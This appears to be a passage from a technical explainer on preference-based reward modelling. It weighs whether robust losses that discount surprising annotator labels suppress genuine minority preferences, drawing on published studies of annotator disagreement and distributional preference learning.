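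## When a surprising label is a real preference

Discounting surprising labels helps if they are mistakes, but some of them record what a careful person wanted. The person may have an unusual taste, know the subject better than other annotators, or have answered a prompt that has no agreed answer. The argument against discounting such labels has four steps:

1. A reward model that gives each response a single score learns mostly from the most common preferences, so its confident predictions reflect them.
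2. People with less common preferences therefore contradict confident predictions more often than others do.
3. A redescending loss reduces the influence of such labels, whatever the reason for them.
4. It therefore reduces these people's influence more than other people's, even if they never make a mistake.

The third step is true by definition, and the first two are hard to deny. The dispute is about how many surprising labels reflect careful judgment, and whether the reward model should represent the people who gave those labels.

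### A consistent minority of one in five

Suppose 100 people compare a brief answer with a detailed one. Eighty always prefer the brief answer, 20 always prefer the detailed one, and nobody makes a mistake. The second column of the table shows the fitted probability of preferring the brief answer when these labels alone determine the margin. The last two columns show the combined pull of the 20 minority labels when the model favours the brief answer by a margin of 1 or 6. The losses have different scales, so these two columns are best compared within each row.

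| Loss | Fitted preference for the brief answer | Minority's pull at margin 1 | Minority's pull at margin 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 80% | 14.6 | 20.0 |
| Huberised, c = 0.5 | 87.5% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Cauchy link | 80% | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% flips | 87.5% | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 97.8% | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | approaches 100% | 4.6 | 0.0007 |

Bradley-Terry averages the minority labels in with the rest, while the Huberised loss gives them less influence but never reduces it to zero. The flip likelihood treats some of the minority labels as recording errors. Any flip rate from 0 to 20% fits these labels equally well, and at 20% every minority label counts as an error.

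Under Hölder-DPO, the minority's labels don't stop the margin from growing. With γ = 2, labels for either answer push equally hard at every margin, so the 80 always outweigh the 20. The same would happen with a majority of 51. With the partially Huberised loss, it happens only when the minority is smaller than 1/(1 + τ), which is a third for τ = 2 and 9% for τ = 10.

The Cauchy link and the flip likelihood silence a minority only when other data creates a large margin against it. If brief answers win clearly on thousands of other pairs, and the model can't distinguish those pairs from the disputed ones, the margin may be near 6 whatever these 100 people choose. The minority's labels then have about a quarter of the pull they had at a margin of 1 under the Cauchy link, and 4% under the flip likelihood. Near a tie, neither loss discounts them much. Specialists' labels also keep most of their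 pull if the model can recognise their subject and they provide most of the labels on it.

Averaging in the minority's labels doesn't get the minority the answers it wants, because the Bradley-Terry model still scores the brief answer 1.39 higher. In DPO with β = 0.1, that margin makes the ratio of the brief answer's probability to the detailed one's about a million times what it was under the reference model.

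### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs and diverged on 39%. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of about 12,000 pairs and diverged on 24%. These figures leave out pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences or called a tie. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. The most common causes in both datasets included the following.

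| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers faults such as invented facts, which some annotators may have missed or minded less. The paper concludes that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotation errors. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and their list has no category for a careless annotator. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so it is easy to find a plausible reason for a disagreement. If every pair had a clear winner and 11.6% of labels flipped at random, four annotators would also disagree on 39% of pairs. The study is therefore good evidence that people could reasonably disagree on many pairs, but weaker evidence that real differences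 in preference produced the conflicting labels.

A redescending loss discounts a label most when it contradicts a large margin, meaning a large gap between the two responses' scores. If disputed pairs had small margins, the loss would have little effect on most minority labels. But in the paper's tests, Bradley-Terry reward models gave a strongly disputed pair a smaller margin than an undisputed one only 44–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Minority labels therefore often contradict large margins, and a redescending loss would discount those labels heavily.

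*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked at the labels that a reward model fails to learn. It compared an open-source model before and after training on HH-RLHF. Agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. The remaining 26% consisted of 18% that the model contradicted both before and after training and 8% that it had predicted correctly before training.

GPT-4 Turbo also judged every response for helpfulness and harmlessness. It found no difference between the responses in 73% of the pairs, and the researchers read pairs themselves and confirmed that many were hard to tell apart. When GPT-4 Turbo did choose one response over the other, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the model predicted that label, but on only 34% of the pairs where both predicted the opposite.

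These results suggest that many surprising labels in HH-RLHF are near-ties and some are mistakes. They can't give an error rate, because GPT-4 Turbo and a reward model would also disagree with a label that reflects a real minority preference. Revel and colleagues leave open whether the labels are noisy or the model is inaccurate. The same caution applies to Hölder-DPO's similar estimate that 25% of Anthropic's HH labels are bad.

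### Strong preferences and hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to omit it, even though the students who need the grant lose far more than the majority gains.

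Ratings could record this difference in strength, but robust losses would discard much of it. Suppose 80 students rate the information −1 and 20 rate it +10, with a noise scale of 1 point. Squared error gives the mean, +1.2. Huber loss with k = 1.345 gives −0.66 and a t model with ν = 4 gives −0.91, so the information would be removed under either one. Squared error does better here, although Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

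Siththaranjan and colleagues study labels that only name a winner. They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from choices alone.

The Borda count depends on which alternatives annotators see. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 survey questions. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking, even with unlimited data.

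Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss when a person prefers A to B is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

This is the probit loss with a noise level that the model predicts from the responses. The noise level also varies in a t model, but independently of what the responses contain.

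The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The share of the variation in scores explained by the responses (r²) was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for the two together. The model's training data did not indicate that the labels followed two sets of instructions. A model trained mostly on labels from one set can treat a label that follows the other as flipped.

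The predicted range can also help avoid harmful responses. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both sets ranked the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. A second version of the method predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. It ranked the harmful response higher only 13.4% of the time when it compared responses by a very low score in the range instead of the mean. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

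*Diverging Preferences* trained similar models, which gave strongly disputed pairs a higher disagreement score than undisputed ones 58–65% of the time. That is better than chance but too unreliable for deciding which individual labels to trust.

### What single labels leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two responses can't separate three explanations of a split. Each person may be inconsistent, people may have lasting differences, or they may see a tie and have to pick something. Code a choice as +1 or −1, and let μ be its average over everyone. Let τ be the variance between people in their own average choices, and α the share of responses that would have been a tie or an abstention. The labels reveal μ, but τ can be anything from zero to

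1 − α − μ²

In the brief-answer example, μ is 0.6, so τ can be as high as 0.64. At that maximum, people fall into two groups with fixed opinions. At τ = 0 and α = 0, everyone prefers the brief answer and 20% of labels flip at random. The labels look the same in both cases, so no loss can distinguish the two cases.

Comparing many different pairs doesn't necessarily help distinguish real preferences from noise. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite rewards to the other half. The labels for every pair then split 50–50, as they would if nobody had any preference. With one label per person, even data from infinitely many people would not reveal the two groups.

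A choice among three responses can reveal groups with opposite preferences. If one group gives three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2 and an equally large group gives them −2, 0 and 2, people choose the responses 44%, 12% and 44% of the time. People without preferences would choose each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with three simulated personalities, two of them opposites, and one choice per user. Three-way choices raised accuracy for the two opposites from 51.5% to 58.4% and from 55.0% to 58.4%, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. Models trained on data with known personalities reached 71–77%, so the theoretical advantage of three-way choices has brought only a modest gain so far.

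Two groups with exactly opposite preferences are a special case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two-way choices identify a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups, apart from exceptional combinations of scores. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), this holds with at least five items if people compare every item with every other. Five items give ten observable probabilities, enough for the nine unknowns (four score differences per group and the groups' relative size). Four items give only six probabilities for seven unknowns. Preference datasets in which each response appears in only one pair are far from having this full set of comparisons.

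### Evidence that separates slips from opinions

The most direct test is to ask the same person again. Saravanan and colleagues show that

disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ/2

In the example, two people disagree 32% of the time. If the groups have fixed opinions, nobody changes their answer when asked again, so the gap between this rate and the rate at which people disagree with themselves is 32 points. If the labels flip at random, people also disagree with themselves 32% of the time, so the gap is zero. The formula assumes that a person's second answer is independent of their first, given their opinion. If people repeat their first answer because they remember it, the formula overestimates lasting disagreement.

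Estimating the gap for each pair separately takes many labels. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels per pair in addition to the repeats. A developer could instead collect repeats for a small sample of pairs and estimate the gap for a whole category, such as medical questions. Letting annotators abstain would reveal α, the share of forced choices.

Annotator identities help distinguish real preferences from noise even without repeated labels. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic ratings from 1 to 5, the share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. An extreme rating is normal for someone at the top of that range, but a t model that ignores identity may treat it as an outlier.

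But using annotators' identities can also work against a minority. Methods that learn each annotator's reliability, such as the one in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016), assume one true order, so a consistent dissenter looks unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues' method could even count the dissenter's labels as support for the majority.

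If a developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, agreement between groups becomes informative. Suppose one person from each group labels a pair and follows Bradley-Terry with that group's margin. When they all agree, the odds that they chose A are

e^(sum of the groups' margins)

so the unanimous labels reveal the average reward. Shirali and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF pairs with labels from three simulated groups that liked long, short and medium-length texts. Reward models trained on unanimous labels agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. The gain required more labels, because the researchers redrew each pair's three labels until they matched.

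Repeated comparisons and annotator identities can show that a disagreement lasts, but not that it deserves weight. An annotator who misreads the instructions will make the same choice every time. Asking annotators for their reasons can expose such a misunderstanding, especially if they give them while choosing. Reasons given afterwards are less trustworthy, since most of Wu's participants justified choices they had never made. Expert review works best for questions of fact, such as whether a lone dissenter noticed a bug in the code, because in a dispute about length or tone an expert only adds another opinion.

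### The case for discounting anyway

Those who favour discounting surprising labels reply that careless labelling hurts minorities too. If 10% of labels flip at random, a 20% minority appears to be 26%, and almost a third of the labels that match its preference are mistakes by the majority. A 5% minority appears to be 14%, and about two-thirds of the matching labels are mistakes. A model that gives all these labels full weight learns a less accurate version of what the minority wants.

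They can also point to how often people contradict themselves. In the small study of repeated judgements described earlier, participants changed 32% of their choices after three days, which is about as often as different people disagree in the well-known datasets. If both rates held for the same pairs, lasting disagreement between people would be small, but the rates were measured on different pairs.

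Keeping every surprising label also rewards manipulation. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that under the Borda count, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Huber loss caps the influence of a surprising label, and a Student-t model reduces that influence as the label becomes more extreme. Both methods limit what a small group can gain by misreporting, but they limit an honest minority's influence just as much.

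The reply is strongest for pairs with a checkable answer, where a label that contradicts a large margin is probably a mistake, and weakest for matters of taste. A developer can use a redescending loss for the first kind of pair and keep the Bradley-Terry loss for the second. For pairs that could be either kind, the developer can use the redescending loss to flag suspicious labels for review and keep each label at full weight until someone has checked it.
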